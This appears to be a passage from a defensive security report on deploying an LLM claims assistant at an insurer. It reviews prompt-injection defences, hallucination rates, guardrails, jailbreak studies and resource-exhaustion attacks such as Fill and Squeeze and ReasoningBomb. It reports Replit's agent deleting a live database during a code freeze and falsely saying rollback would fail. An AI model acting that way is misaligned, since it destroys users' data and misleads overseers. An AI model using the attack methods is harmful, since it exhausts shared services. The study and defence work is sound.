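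In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. This was not a demanding test, because the attacks were fixed and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any defence. Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested this family of defences mostly on fixed attacks, which made earlier defences look stronger than they were. In their own small test, which used one weak model and one handwritten attack template, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed specifically against Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

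The insurer can use different designs for different tasks. Paying an invoice follows the same steps every time, so it suits a fixed plan. The steps for finding out why a claim has stalled vary, so the handler can use a more flexible assistant for that, in a separate session with read-only tools.

### OWASP's Agent Control Standard

Each agent framework has its own way of checking tool calls, so a company that uses several has to rewrite its rules for each one. OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is meant to solve this by defining hooks, the points at which a platform lets outside code inspect and control what an agent does. A company could then write a rule once, such as "no payment above €2,500", and enforce it in every framework that supports the standard.

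The standard is still young. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates version 0.1.0 to 27 May 2026. Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, is a founding contributor. The launch announcement on Business Wire included a call for platform developers to take part, and OWASP announced in September that it had received the standard as a donation. A roadmap in a copy of the ACS code repository puts blocking and changing actions over MCP, the common tool protocol, in the third stage, after logging and inventories. The copy may be out of date, but a buyer should ask whether a product can already block a payment or only record it.

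The buyer should also ask which ACS the product supports, because Microsoft publishes a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials. The insurer has only one payment tool to protect, so it can write the security checks itself now. If it keeps its rules in a separate file, it can move them to a standard later.

### Damage without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted his company's live database. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to change anything without permission. The agent told him a rollback would not work, but he tried one and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced the company would separate development databases from live ones.

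Nobody had hijacked the agent. Lemkin's instruction was only text in a prompt, which a model may fail to follow. If the agent's database account had lacked permission to delete, the database would have rejected the command. OWASP defines excessive agency by the damage that becomes possible, regardless of what made the model go wrong.

Users can also make unsafe requests. One model in Mikhalev's test followed none of the hidden instructions but tried 18 times to send data outside the company at users' request. The restricted email tool blocked these attempts as well.

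Fixed plans help less against mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw agents return data for similar machines or dates when they could not find data for the requested ones. The program was complete before the agent answered, so it sometimes continued with the wrong data. The insurer's assistant could calculate a payment from last year's policy in the same way. Ordinary code should therefore compare the claim number and policy year of every result with those in the request.

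The insurer can also make mistakes easier to reverse. The assistant's database account can add a payment proposal but can't change or delete a claim, and developers test new versions on copies of the data. The insurer holds approved payments until the evening so that handlers have time to cancel them. A limit on the number of proposals per hour gives staff time to notice an error before the assistant repeats it many times.

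### When human approval works

Approval works best for rare, important actions that the approver can check against something other than the model's description. An approver who sees only a summary written by a hijacked assistant is checking the attacker's version of events. For a payment, she needs to see the original invoice beside the amount, and the account holder's name from the insurer's register. Approval also requires an action that the approver can see, and EchoLeak involved no such action.

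Human approval becomes less reliable as the volume of payments grows. Suppose the insurer makes 100 claims payments on each of 250 working days, or 25,000 a year. At the threat register's assumed rate of one successful payment hijack a year, with one false payment per hijack, someone who approves everything without looking will be right about fraud 99.996% of the time. Checking each payment carefully for two minutes would take three hours and twenty minutes a day, and a busy department will be tempted to cut that work first.

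Meta mentions that users may blindly confirm warnings, which weakens its rule, but doesn't say how often this happens. The *AgentDyn* experiments show how pressure to skip confirmation arises. Agents asked for confirmation so often that Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking, which was reasonable in a simulation with no real money.

The insurer can test its approvers by adding a few false proposals every week, which the payment system cancels automatically if someone approves them. If approvers miss more than one in ten of these, they probably have too many proposals to check. Ordinary code should then reject the obvious errors first, so that people see fewer proposals and have more reason to read each one.

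### Redesigning the payment tool

In the original design, the assistant supplies the claim number, the amount and the account. Each payment can be as high as the handler's limit of €10,000, and a clerk releases the day's list of 100 payments in one step. An invoice that hijacks the assistant could fill the whole list with fraudulent payments, causing the €1 million loss given in the threat register.

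In the new design, a fixed program runs when the handler presses a button in the open claim. The reading model may return only a number. Code checks the number against the claim's limits and takes the account from a register that staff verify by phone. All the figures here are invented.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Any number the assistant writes | The verified account in the register |
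| Highest amount | €10,000 per payment | €2,500 per claim and €100,000 per day for all claims together |
| When outside text is read | Before the assistant chooses its actions | After the program has fixed them |
| Release | 100 payments in one step | One at a time, beside the original invoice |
| Largest loss from one hijacked claim | €1 million | €2,500 |
| Largest loss in one day | €1 million | €100,000 |
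| Payments prepared with the assistant | 100 a day | 70 a day |

A dishonest policyholder with a verified account could still inflate his own claim, so the insurer needs the €2,500 limit as well as the register. The limit applies to each claim, not each invoice, so he can't get around it by uploading fifteen invoices. He would need 40 claims to reach the daily limit. These limits work only if the payment system enforces them and the assistant has no other way to pay. A criminal would probably target the phone check that protects the register next.

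The cost is in handlers' time. If a handler takes ten minutes to prepare a payment by hand, the 30 payments that no longer qualify take 300 minutes a day. Checking the other 70 individually takes another 140 minutes. Together that is about 1,830 hours a year, or €92,000 at €50 an hour.

The tool still saves eight minutes on each of the 70 payments, worth about €117,000 a year. At one hijacked claim a year, it adds at most €1,500 to the insurer's fraud losses. Ordinary mistakes cost another €90,000 if the new amount check catches none of them. On these figures, the tool is worth keeping, but only just. If it saved six minutes per payment, the benefit would fall to €87,500, and the insurer should keep the tool only if the amount check prevented at least €4,000 in mistakes.

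The day after a storm, the assistant may reach the daily limit before noon. Handlers then prepare the remaining payments by hand, or two managers raise the limit for that day in the payment system, which the assistant cannot access.

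## Catching false and harmful output

Even with limits on payments, the assistant can give a policyholder the wrong deadline, and this can happen when nobody is attacking it. It can also produce harmful or unlawful content, such as advice on staging a burglary, or return text that looks harmless to a reader but that a browser or database treats as a command. Each failure needs its own check, because an abuse filter will not catch a wrong date in a polite sentence.

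### Why models make mistakes with the documents in front of them

A model produces likely text, and a sentence about an appeal deadline reads equally well with 14 days or 60. Retrieval can put the correct number in the prompt, but errors persist even when the engine and its cache work correctly. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval systems, gives several reasons. The search may return passages on the right topic that don't contain the answer. Documents may contradict each other, and models can overlook facts in the middle of a long prompt. If the application works in several steps, a detail the model invents early goes into later prompts, where it looks like any other fact.

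Suppose a policyholder asks whether her policy covers cables chewed by a marten, and the search returns a clause on animal damage that doesn't settle the question. The right reply is that a claims handler will have to decide. But a model trained on many other insurers' policies may answer with the rule those policies usually apply.

### How often answers go beyond the documents

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often 35 open-weight models running on vLLM invented answers to questions about documents. Roig filled a database with made-up facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so software could score the answers without a human or AI judge. Some questions were about people, things or details that the documents did not contain, so any specific answer to them was an invention.

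| Prompt length | Models tested | Lowest rate of invented answers | Models below 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.19% | 7 |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.19% | 5 |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.25% | 0 |

The median model invented an answer to about a quarter of these questions at the shortest length. Part of the rise in the table occurs because fewer models took the longest test, and the best one at 32,000 tokens was not among them. But individual models also got worse. GLM 4.6 invented answers to 7% of the questions at the shortest length and 70% at the longest. The insurer should therefore send the model a few relevant passages instead of the whole claim file.

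These rates apply only to questions without an answer in the documents. If the insurer's users ask 1,000 questions a day and the documents lack the answer to 5% of them, the median model would invent about 12 answers a day and the best model about four a week.

A model that is good at finding facts can still invent answers when the facts are missing. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions that a single document could answer, but invented answers to 53% of the questions that had none. The insurer's acceptance test would miss this weakness because it uses old claims questions with known answers, so it also needs questions that the documents can't answer. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably fix the problem, since a higher temperature produced fewer invented answers in 53% of the combinations of model, prompt length and hardware.

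Roig works for an AI vendor, Kamiwaza AI, but released all the raw outputs for others to check. The models Roig tested are about a year old. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) tested two newer closed models on 47 scientific questions, each with ten documents. About 90% of the documents GPT-5.5 cited were relevant, but the cited documents supported only 42% of its claims. Claude Opus 4.7 cited only relevant documents, which supported 53% of its claims. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model that received selected extracts, had 74% of its claims supported.

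Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two closed models answered mostly from memory. The test was small, a single AI model judged the answers, and the prompt did not require the models to stay strictly within the documents. An unsupported claim can also be true, but at an insurer, a statement that is true of most household policies may be false for the one in question.

Published rates of unsupported content are hard to compare because some tests count claims and others count answers. If 95% of claims have support and each answer contains ten independent claims, about 40% of answers contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.95^10). Rates also vary widely between models when the counting method is the same. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes an older collection of human-checked answers in which 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contained unsupported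 content, compared with 51.2% of Llama 2 7B's.

### Checking an answer against its sources

The easiest check is to show the policy clause beside each answer. Ordinary code can confirm that a quoted sentence appears word for word in the current policy, which stops invented quotations, but it cannot tell whether the sentence supports the answer.

A fitting citation doesn't prove that the model used the source. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) explains that a model can write an answer from memory and then attach a matching passage. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that up to 57% of citations in an earlier study were of this kind. This matters little to a handler who reads the clause and can see whether it supports the answer, but it matters more if the application treats the presence of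 a citation as a sign of reliability.

A second model can check whether each claim in the answer follows from the passages, but it is hard to know how well it does this. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used one model to rewrite unsupported claims and three others to judge the results. The share of answers with unsupported content fell by 28 percentage points according to a Qwen model, 21 according to a Llama model and 1.5 according to a Gemma model. The insurer should therefore compare its checking model's verdicts with those of experienced handlers on a few hundred answers.

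All three judges found fewer unsupported claims when the system deleted doubtful claims than when it rewrote them. Rewriting can also introduce new errors. For example, one method replaced a claim about ambiance with a sentence about the menu. Michaels and Johnson filtered the passages beforehand and removed unsupported citations afterwards. This raised the share of claims that the cited documents supported from 74.1% to 75.8%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance. If the insurer's second model flags a claim, the application should delete it or send the question to a handler.

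For deadlines and amounts, the insurer can use fixed business rules instead. When a policyholder asks how long she has to appeal, code adds 60 days to the date of the decision letter and inserts the result into a sentence approved by the legal department. For a letter dated 3 March, the answer is 2 May. The application holds back any other reply that contains a date or amount that matches neither the claim file nor a calculated value. These rules are more reliable than a second model, but they cover only the questions developers foresaw. They also give a wrong result if the date in the file is wrong.

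### Who pays for a wrong answer

The airline in the bereavement case was Air Canada, as Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha explain in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*. Jake Moffatt asked its chatbot about fares after his grandmother died in 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced rate within 90 days, but another page on the airline's website ruled this out. Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements, an argument the tribunal called "remarkable". In 2024, the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to be accurate, and that a customer could not be expected to know which part of the website was right. The airline had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

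In a more recent case, on 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for statements about other companies in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Heaton (2026) explains in *You can't blame the AI* that the summaries had linked two publishers to scams, although none of the cited sources did. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this defence and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Google calls the errors isolated and plans to challenge the judgment, according to TechCentral's *Google on the hook for what its AI tells users, court rules* (2026). If the ruling stands, an insurer in Germany could not rely on source links to protect it from liability.

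Courts differ on liability for a chatbot's false answers. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* describes a general-purpose chatbot that gave a Chinese user a false campus address and promised him ¥100,000 if it was wrong. The court dismissed his claim in January 2026. It held that the promise did not bind the provider, which had to take reasonable measures and warn users but not guarantee accuracy. The insurer's position is closer to Air Canada's, because its assistant answers customers' questions about the insurer's own product. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) predicts that an English court would reason much as the Canadian tribunal did, though how much supervision counts as reasonable is still unsettled. Records of tests and checks would help the insurer show that it took care.

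The messages a chatbot receives can also create legal problems. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* warns that a customer's message may invoke a legal right without reaching the department that has to act on it. If a policyholder types "I want to appeal" on the insurer's website, the application should register an appeal or tell her clearly that she hasn't filed one yet.

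### How guardrail models classify requests and replies

Guardrails for harmful content resemble the detectors for injected instructions, but they look for content such as hate speech or help with a crime. A typical guardrail is a language model trained on examples that people or other models have labelled safe or unsafe. It checks the request before the main model reads it, then checks the reply together with the request. The request gives context for a reply such as "Yes, that amount is enough", which could be about paint or poison. The guardrail returns a verdict and sometimes a category, and the application then blocks the text, alerts a person or only logs the event. Checking a complete reply delays it, because the application must hold it until the guardrail has finished.

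*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts and on replies from four models, two of them altered to rarely refuse. The most balanced guardrail for prompts, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.6% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 9.1% of the safe ones. For replies, YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 10.6% and wrongly flagged 14.8%. Other guardrails either blocked a lot of safe text or missed much of the unsafe text.

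The guardrails did worst on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. This reasoning can contain harmful detail even when the model refuses in its final reply, so the insurer should not show it to policyholders.

Wrong flags often come from words that are harmless in context. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example of a pupil who asks how not to "bomb the test at school". Claims files are full of such language, because policyholders report explosions, break-ins and injuries. Before turning on a guardrail, the insurer should measure wrong flags on its own past claims.

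### Models and guardrails under sustained attack

Main models also refuse harmful requests themselves, and jailbreaks are attempts to get around those refusals. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three Anthropic models with automated attackers and 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed that it had succeeded. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 2.72% for Claude Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

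The low rate for Fable 5 partly reflects how often it gave no answer. It responded to 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. Among the attempts that received a response, attacks that the software kept revising succeeded at similar rates across the models, between 9.7% and 12.1%, but single persuasive messages succeeded 0.7% of the time against Fable 5 and 9.5% against Fable 5.1. Giving no answer is a good response to a harmful request, but these figures don't show whether Fable 5 also refuses ordinary requests more often.

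Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the size of its decline is uncertain. The tests also left out the filters and monitoring normally used with a model. Even so, the insurer can't assume that a newer version is harder to jailbreak. The insurer's own open-weight model may well do worse than these three, since the open-weight models in Cisco's tests were jailbroken in most longer conversations.

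Guardrails and main models can have different weaknesses. Requests disguised with simple codes succeeded 0.2% of the time or less against each of the two Anthropic models tested with them, but they were the hardest attacks for the guardrails that Wu and colleagues tested. This is a reason to use both, and to check the reply as well as the request.

The best guardrails can withstand prolonged attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports more than 1,700 hours of attacks on a system that first screens every exchange with low-compute classifiers and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. No attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The system refused 0.05% of normal traffic. An early prototype had refused far too much, and its successor, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional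 Classifiers* (2025), still raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic designed these classifiers for a narrow group of extremely dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons, so a filter that must also recognise insults and fraud will probably make more mistakes.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large public chatbot receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

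correct alarms = 100 × 0.95 = 95

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.01 = 999

The filter raises 1,094 alarms, of which only 95 (8.7%) are correct. It is fairly accurate, but harmless requests are so much more common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the harmful ones. Reviewing the alarms at two minutes each would take about 36 hours of work a day. With the error rates that *TRACE* reports for PolyGuard, the filter would raise about 9,200 alarms, of which 1% would be correct.

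A second filter can examine just the 1,094 flagged requests. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first filter's, about 90 correct alarms and 10 false ones would remain. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because an odd phrase that causes an error in one filter is likely to cause one in another.

Most guardrails can return a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the application acts. A low threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones. The best setting depends on how common harmful requests are and what each kind of mistake costs. The table uses invented costs to compare two settings. The strict one catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, while the lenient one catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.05%.

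| | Public chatbot | Internal claims tool |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful requests per day | 100 | 1 |
| Cost of missing a harmful request | €500 | €500 |
| Cost of a false alarm | €5 | €10 |
| Daily cost with the strict setting | €7,495 | €1,025 |
| Daily cost with the lenient setting | €15,250 | €200 |

The public chatbot should use the strict setting and the claims tool the lenient one. Handlers log in under their own names and rarely ask for anything harmful, so nearly every alarm would interrupt legitimate work. A handler who suspects fraud may need to ask how someone could make a deliberate kitchen fire look accidental, a question the public chatbot should refuse. The insurer already runs separate engines for handlers and policyholders, so it can give each group its own threshold.

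The response to an alarm can differ too. In the claims tool, the application can show a warning and log the event without blocking the answer. On the website, a policyholder who mentions suicide after losing her home should reach a person quickly. The threshold for that alarm should be very low, because a false alarm leads only to a short conversation.

### When other software reads the output

Text that passes all these checks can still be dangerous to a program. OWASP calls this risk improper output handling, and Cyber Security News lists model-written code, database queries and web markup among its sources. The risk arises when a program doesn't separate data from commands.

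A repairer's invoice might contain a line of web markup in the company name field, which the assistant then copies into its answer. If the claims application inserts the answer directly into its web page, the handler's browser may run the line as a script with her login. To prevent this, the application escapes the answer by replacing the characters that begin a markup tag with codes that the browser displays as ordinary symbols. The handler then sees the markup as text in the company name, and the browser doesn't run it.

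If the model supplies only a value for a database query, such as a surname, parameterising the query keeps that value separate from the command. This does not work if the model writes the whole query, because the command itself then comes from an untrusted source. The insurer's developers should write the queries and let the model choose among them. If analysts need free-form queries, the database account that runs them should be able to read only the tables that the analyst may see.

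According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 edition also covers terminals (the text windows in which administrators work) and programs that automatically load outside content named in a reply, as in EchoLeak. Terminals act on invisible control codes that change colours or move the cursor. Text containing these codes could overwrite a line on an administrator's screen and make a failed login look like a successful backup.

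| Where the output goes | What the text could do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | Run a script with the user's login | Escape markup and load no outside content |
| Database | Read or delete other records | Use prewritten queries with separate values |
| Terminal or log viewer | Hide or replace lines on the screen | Remove control codes |
| Command line | Start a second command | Run one fixed program and pass the text as a single argument |
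| Spreadsheet | Run as a formula | Store the cell as text |

Before any of this, the application should validate the output by comparing it with a description of what is allowed. For a payment proposal, the amount must be a positive number of at most €2,500, and the claim number must match the open claim's. If a value fails, the application rejects the whole proposal, because guessing the intended value could turn a harmless error into a payment.

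Free text such as names can't follow rules this strict. Developers sometimes try to protect a database by banning apostrophes, because an apostrophe can end a value and let the text after it run as a command, but then a policyholder named O'Neill can't file a claim. The application can store her name correctly by sending it to the database separately from the command, and display it correctly by escaping it. Escaping has to happen at the last step, when the text's destination is known, because a name that is safe in a database query may still be dangerous on a web page.

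## Preventing one user from exhausting compute or budget

If one user exhausts the shared memory or budget, a handler can't get an answer, however accurate the system is. An attacker can cause this deliberately, but an analyst can also cause it by accident by submitting four thousand claim files at nine in the morning.

### How many requests fit in memory

How many requests fit in the KV cache depends on how much of it each token takes up. For a standard model, the formula is

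bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value

The 2 counts the two vectors, a key and a value, that each KV head stores, and the head dimension is the length of each vector. With the same figures as for separate caches (80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 16-bit values), the insurer's model needs 327,680 bytes (320 KiB) per token.

| Tokens per request | Cache per request | Requests that fit on the whole server (500 GB free) | Requests that fit on one of two engines (180 GB free) |
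|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.3 GB | 381 | 137 |
| 131,072 | 43 GB | 11 | 4 |

Without limits on length, anyone who can send four or five very long requests can fill the policyholders' engine.

These figures assume that every request has reached its full length, that no two requests share cached text, and that the engine can use all the memory the weights leave free. In practice, an engine reserves some memory. If it used only 90% of the GPUs' memory, the whole server would have 436 GB for the cache, enough for 332 short requests. Standing instructions shared between requests or 8-bit cache values would make room for more requests, and some newer models store less per token than the formula gives.

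### From sponge examples to endless replies

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that attackers can slow a model down because two inputs of the same length can require very different amounts of work. One reason is the way models split text into tokens. The rare word "Athazagoraphobia" became 4 tokens, but 7 when one letter was mistyped. A 50-character input raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translator from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds. The final version of the paper reported that such inputs increased energy use by a factor of 10 to 200. The paper advised engineers to plan for the worst case instead of the average.

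Later attacks made language models write for as long as possible. Engorgio suppresses the token that ends a reply, and LoopLLM makes the model repeat itself. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested how such attacks affect other users of the same server. They ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU with vLLM and made half to three quarters of the requests malicious. Other users' time to first token rose by only 3% to 5.7%, and the time between tokens by about 7%.

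Continuous batching explains the small effect. A hostile request occupies one place in the batch, and short requests keep entering and leaving through the others. While the server has spare capacity and memory, the average delay that one hostile request adds to another user's first token is at most

T / B

where T is the time the engine needs to process the hostile prompt and B the number of places in the batch. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds, this is about 6 milliseconds. The length of the hostile reply doesn't appear in the formula.

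### When the cache is full

The protection ends when memory runs out. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If 2 GB of cache is free and the next request needs 40 GB, vLLM stops admitting requests, and the short requests behind the large one have to wait even if they would fit.

Running requests also need more memory with each token they produce. When memory runs out, the engine evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the queue. Later it must recompute that request's cache or copy it back from the computer's main memory. A few extra tokens can force the engine to redo the work of a long request, and near the memory limit it may evict and restore requests repeatedly.

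Wang and colleagues named their attack Fill and Squeeze after these two effects. The table shows other users' average time to first token in seconds. Fill and Squeeze used ordinary-looking text in these tests.

| Model | No attack | Engorgio | ExtendAttack | Fill and Squeeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.85 | 11.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.13 | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 8B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 13.29 | 5.31 |

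The paper's headline slowdown of 75 to 742 times compares Fill and Squeeze with no attack on the Qwen and Gemma models. The slowdown on the DeepSeek model was 68 times. A second range, 20 to 280 times, compares Fill and Squeeze with earlier attacks, but it overstates the advance on the strongest of them, ExtendAttack, which makes models reason at length. On the DeepSeek model, ExtendAttack alone caused a longer delay than Fill and Squeeze did with ordinary text, and combining the two raised the delay only from 13.3 to 16.1 seconds. A third range, 1.5 to 4 times, is also a comparison with earlier attacks, but it is for the time per token after the reply has started.

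Some earlier attacks did harm other users. ExtendAttack caused hundreds or thousands of evictions and long waits, whereas Engorgio caused no evictions and no noticeable wait for the first token. This supports the paper's main argument that a full cache, rather than a long reply in itself, blocks other users.

In the tests in the table, Fill and Squeeze cost less than a dollar per run on average at the prices the researchers assumed. But they used small models on a single server with default settings and no quotas. Spreading the model over eight GPUs instead of two defeated an attack of fixed strength, though a real attacker could send more requests. SGLang is vulnerable as well as vLLM. It reserves memory for tokens a request has yet to produce, so even attacks that ignored the state of the cache could sometimes fill it.

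### Models that reason too long

The steps a reasoning model writes before its answer use GPU time and memory. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that these hidden tokens made up 94.7% of the cost of the median run with reasoning turned on. Some of these tokens are wasted. Microsoft cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as a non-reasoning model on a trivial question, without being more accurate.

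Attackers can increase the waste by asking short questions that set off long reasoning. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write such questions in natural-sounding language. The models they tested produced 19,263 reasoning tokens on average, and the attack as a whole drew six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions. Detectors that checked both the question and the reply caught 1.6% of the attacks.

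In a simulation with a limit of about 32,000 tokens per reply, hostile requests made up 10% of the traffic but took 64.3% of the computing time, and ordinary users' throughput fell by about half. For these shares to be right, each hostile request must have taken about 16 times as long as an ordinary one:

(0.1 × 16.2) / (0.1 × 16.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.643

That is well above the six- or sevenfold difference in tokens, so the simulated ordinary requests may have been unusually short.

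Wang and colleagues found that long replies hardly affect other users, but their experiment, unlike this one, measured the wait for the first token while the batch had free places. On a busy server, a hostile request that holds a place for ten minutes takes time that dozens of ordinary requests could have used.

An attacker can trigger long reasoning without typing the question. *CODE* (2026) describes how poisoned documents in a retrieval store can do this, and *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) lists backdoors in the model as another route. At the insurer, an uploaded invoice could trigger long reasoning when a handler opens it. The assistant can answer most questions about cover without long reasoning, so the insurer should enable long reasoning only for tasks where its own tests show a benefit.

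### Agents that keep calling tools

Limiting the length of each reply doesn't cap an agent's total usage, because an agent can make hundreds of model calls for a single task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) altered tool servers so that they repeatedly prompted the agent to make another long call before returning the result. The agent usually completed its task, so the user had no reason to complain. With one Llama model on one benchmark, 96.2% of the attacks produced the intended long chain of calls and still ended in a correct answer.

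The attack increased output by as much as 658-fold, from 87 tokens per query to 57,255. At $1.50 per million output tokens, the longer run costs only about 9 cents, so the more serious damage was to other users. The attack filled 35% to 74% of the KV cache on a server with eight large GPUs, compared with under 1% normally, and roughly halved the throughput of a harmless job running beside it. Two guardrail models that read the full record of each run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, since the text contained nothing harmful.

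The cost of such a run grows faster than the number of calls because the application sends old tool results again each time. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N calls as

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T

where P is the length of the first prompt and T the average length of a tool result. With a 3,000-token prompt and 1,000-token results, 10 calls process 75,000 input tokens and 40 calls process 900,000. Four times as many calls therefore cost twelve times as much. Prefix caching can avoid much of the recomputation, but the text still takes up memory.

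In their tests, 69 attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and up to $3.40, while nine ordinary sessions cost at most $0.025 each. Total input reached 14,293 times the length of the first prompt, but that ratio is large partly because the sessions began with a trigger of only 2 to 10 tokens. The dollar figures are therefore a better guide to the damage.

Many expensive loops occur without an attacker. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran their budgets. In the wider catalogue of 110 reports, which also covers missing features, the largest group concerns agents that kept retrying a failed step. The largest reported loss was about $2,150. Khan searched for complaints about costs, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs across many products but not how common it is.

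### What each control misses

According to Invicti, OWASP no longer considers request limits sufficient and, in its 2026 list, calls for limits on token use, along with spending caps and automatic cut-offs for agents. These controls have to be combined because each leaves a gap that another covers.

| Control | What it prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit per user | One person using far more than a normal share | Many accounts acting together |
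| Cap on prompt and reply length | One request filling the cache | Many medium-sized requests |
| Reserved memory per department | One department displacing another | Users within the same department |
| Fair scheduling | A long request blocking short ones | Memory that running requests already hold |
| Admission control | More work entering than the cache can hold | Hostile requests that fit |
| Spending cap | An unlimited bill | Honest users who lose access when the money runs out |
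| Loop breaker | An agent repeating itself | A loop that looks like progress |

None of them would have stopped the single client in GRIEF's test, whose valid requests overloaded the CPU without filling the cache.

Good evidence supports **length caps**. When Wang and colleagues attacked a Llama model limited to 8,192 tokens, other users waited no longer for their first token than they did without an attack. The researchers object that such caps rule out useful work on long documents, but this matters less for an insurer whose assistant answers more reliably from a few relevant passages. On the insurer's own engine, the cap on replies also covers reasoning. Khan warns that outside providers may charge for hidden reasoning beyond the requested output limit, so a customer also has to set the provider's separate limit on reasoning.

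**Reserved memory** is harder to obtain. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes quotas for the whole cache, each department and each user's session. *Token Latency Fairness* (2026) tries to avoid leaving reserved memory idle. It gives each client a fair share of the cache, f, and estimates how much of the client's data, R, the engine could restore within an acceptable delay. It protects only the difference, f − R, from eviction. For example, if three departments shared 180 GB, each would have a fair share of 60 GB. If the engine could restore 15 GB of each department's data quickly enough, it would protect 45 GB per department and leave the remaining 45 GB for whoever needed it.

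Neither vLLM nor SGLang has a setting for fairness between classes of users, according to *A Biophysically-Inspired Feedback Controller for Multi-Class Cache Fairness* (2026). The insurer can approximate this fairness at the gateway by limiting how many tokens each department may have in progress, but the gateway cannot control which cached data the engine evicts.

Fair scheduling lets the engine skip a request that doesn't fit and admit a smaller one behind it. Wang and colleagues expect this to remove most of the queue blocking, but they didn't test it. Long requests could then wait indefinitely behind a stream of short ones, and an attacker could switch to short requests. Wang and colleagues also suggest evicting the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one, which would disadvantage honest users with long files.

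**Spending caps** set monthly on a department's key don't identify which task is out of control, and an attacker who exhausts one locks out the whole department. Microsoft describes a cap for each run, meaning one task with all its model calls. In its first version, two agents working on the same task each kept their own count, so a $2 cap allowed them to spend $4. Microsoft fixed this with one shared record of spending. As a run nears its limit, the system first switches to a cheaper model or shortens the prompt, and it stops the run only if that fails. In 27 trials, the average cost fell from $0.068 to $0.014 per run, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These figures don't measure whether the cheaper answers were as good.

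**Loop breakers** can also stop legitimate work. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with one model and 24 long tasks, the agent completed 13 tasks under a fixed cap of $0.10 and 22 under a budget that grew only when software could verify progress. The software has to check progress itself rather than rely on the tools' reports, because the tools that Zhou and colleagues altered reported progress after every valid call. For the insurer's assistant, progress could mean finding a claim record it had not yet read.

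Summarising old tool results also helps. On tasks that needed earlier results, agents that kept short summaries succeeded in 10 of 12 cases with one provider and 11 of 12 with another, while agents that deleted the results succeeded in only 2 of 12 with either. Buyers can't assume a tool comes with such protections. Zhang and colleagues examined 3,830 public code repositories of tool servers and related software and found a visible safeguard of any kind in only 71.

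The insurer's payment program doesn't need a loop breaker because it follows a fixed series of steps, but the more flexible assistant that investigates stalled claims does need one.

### A quota for the insurer

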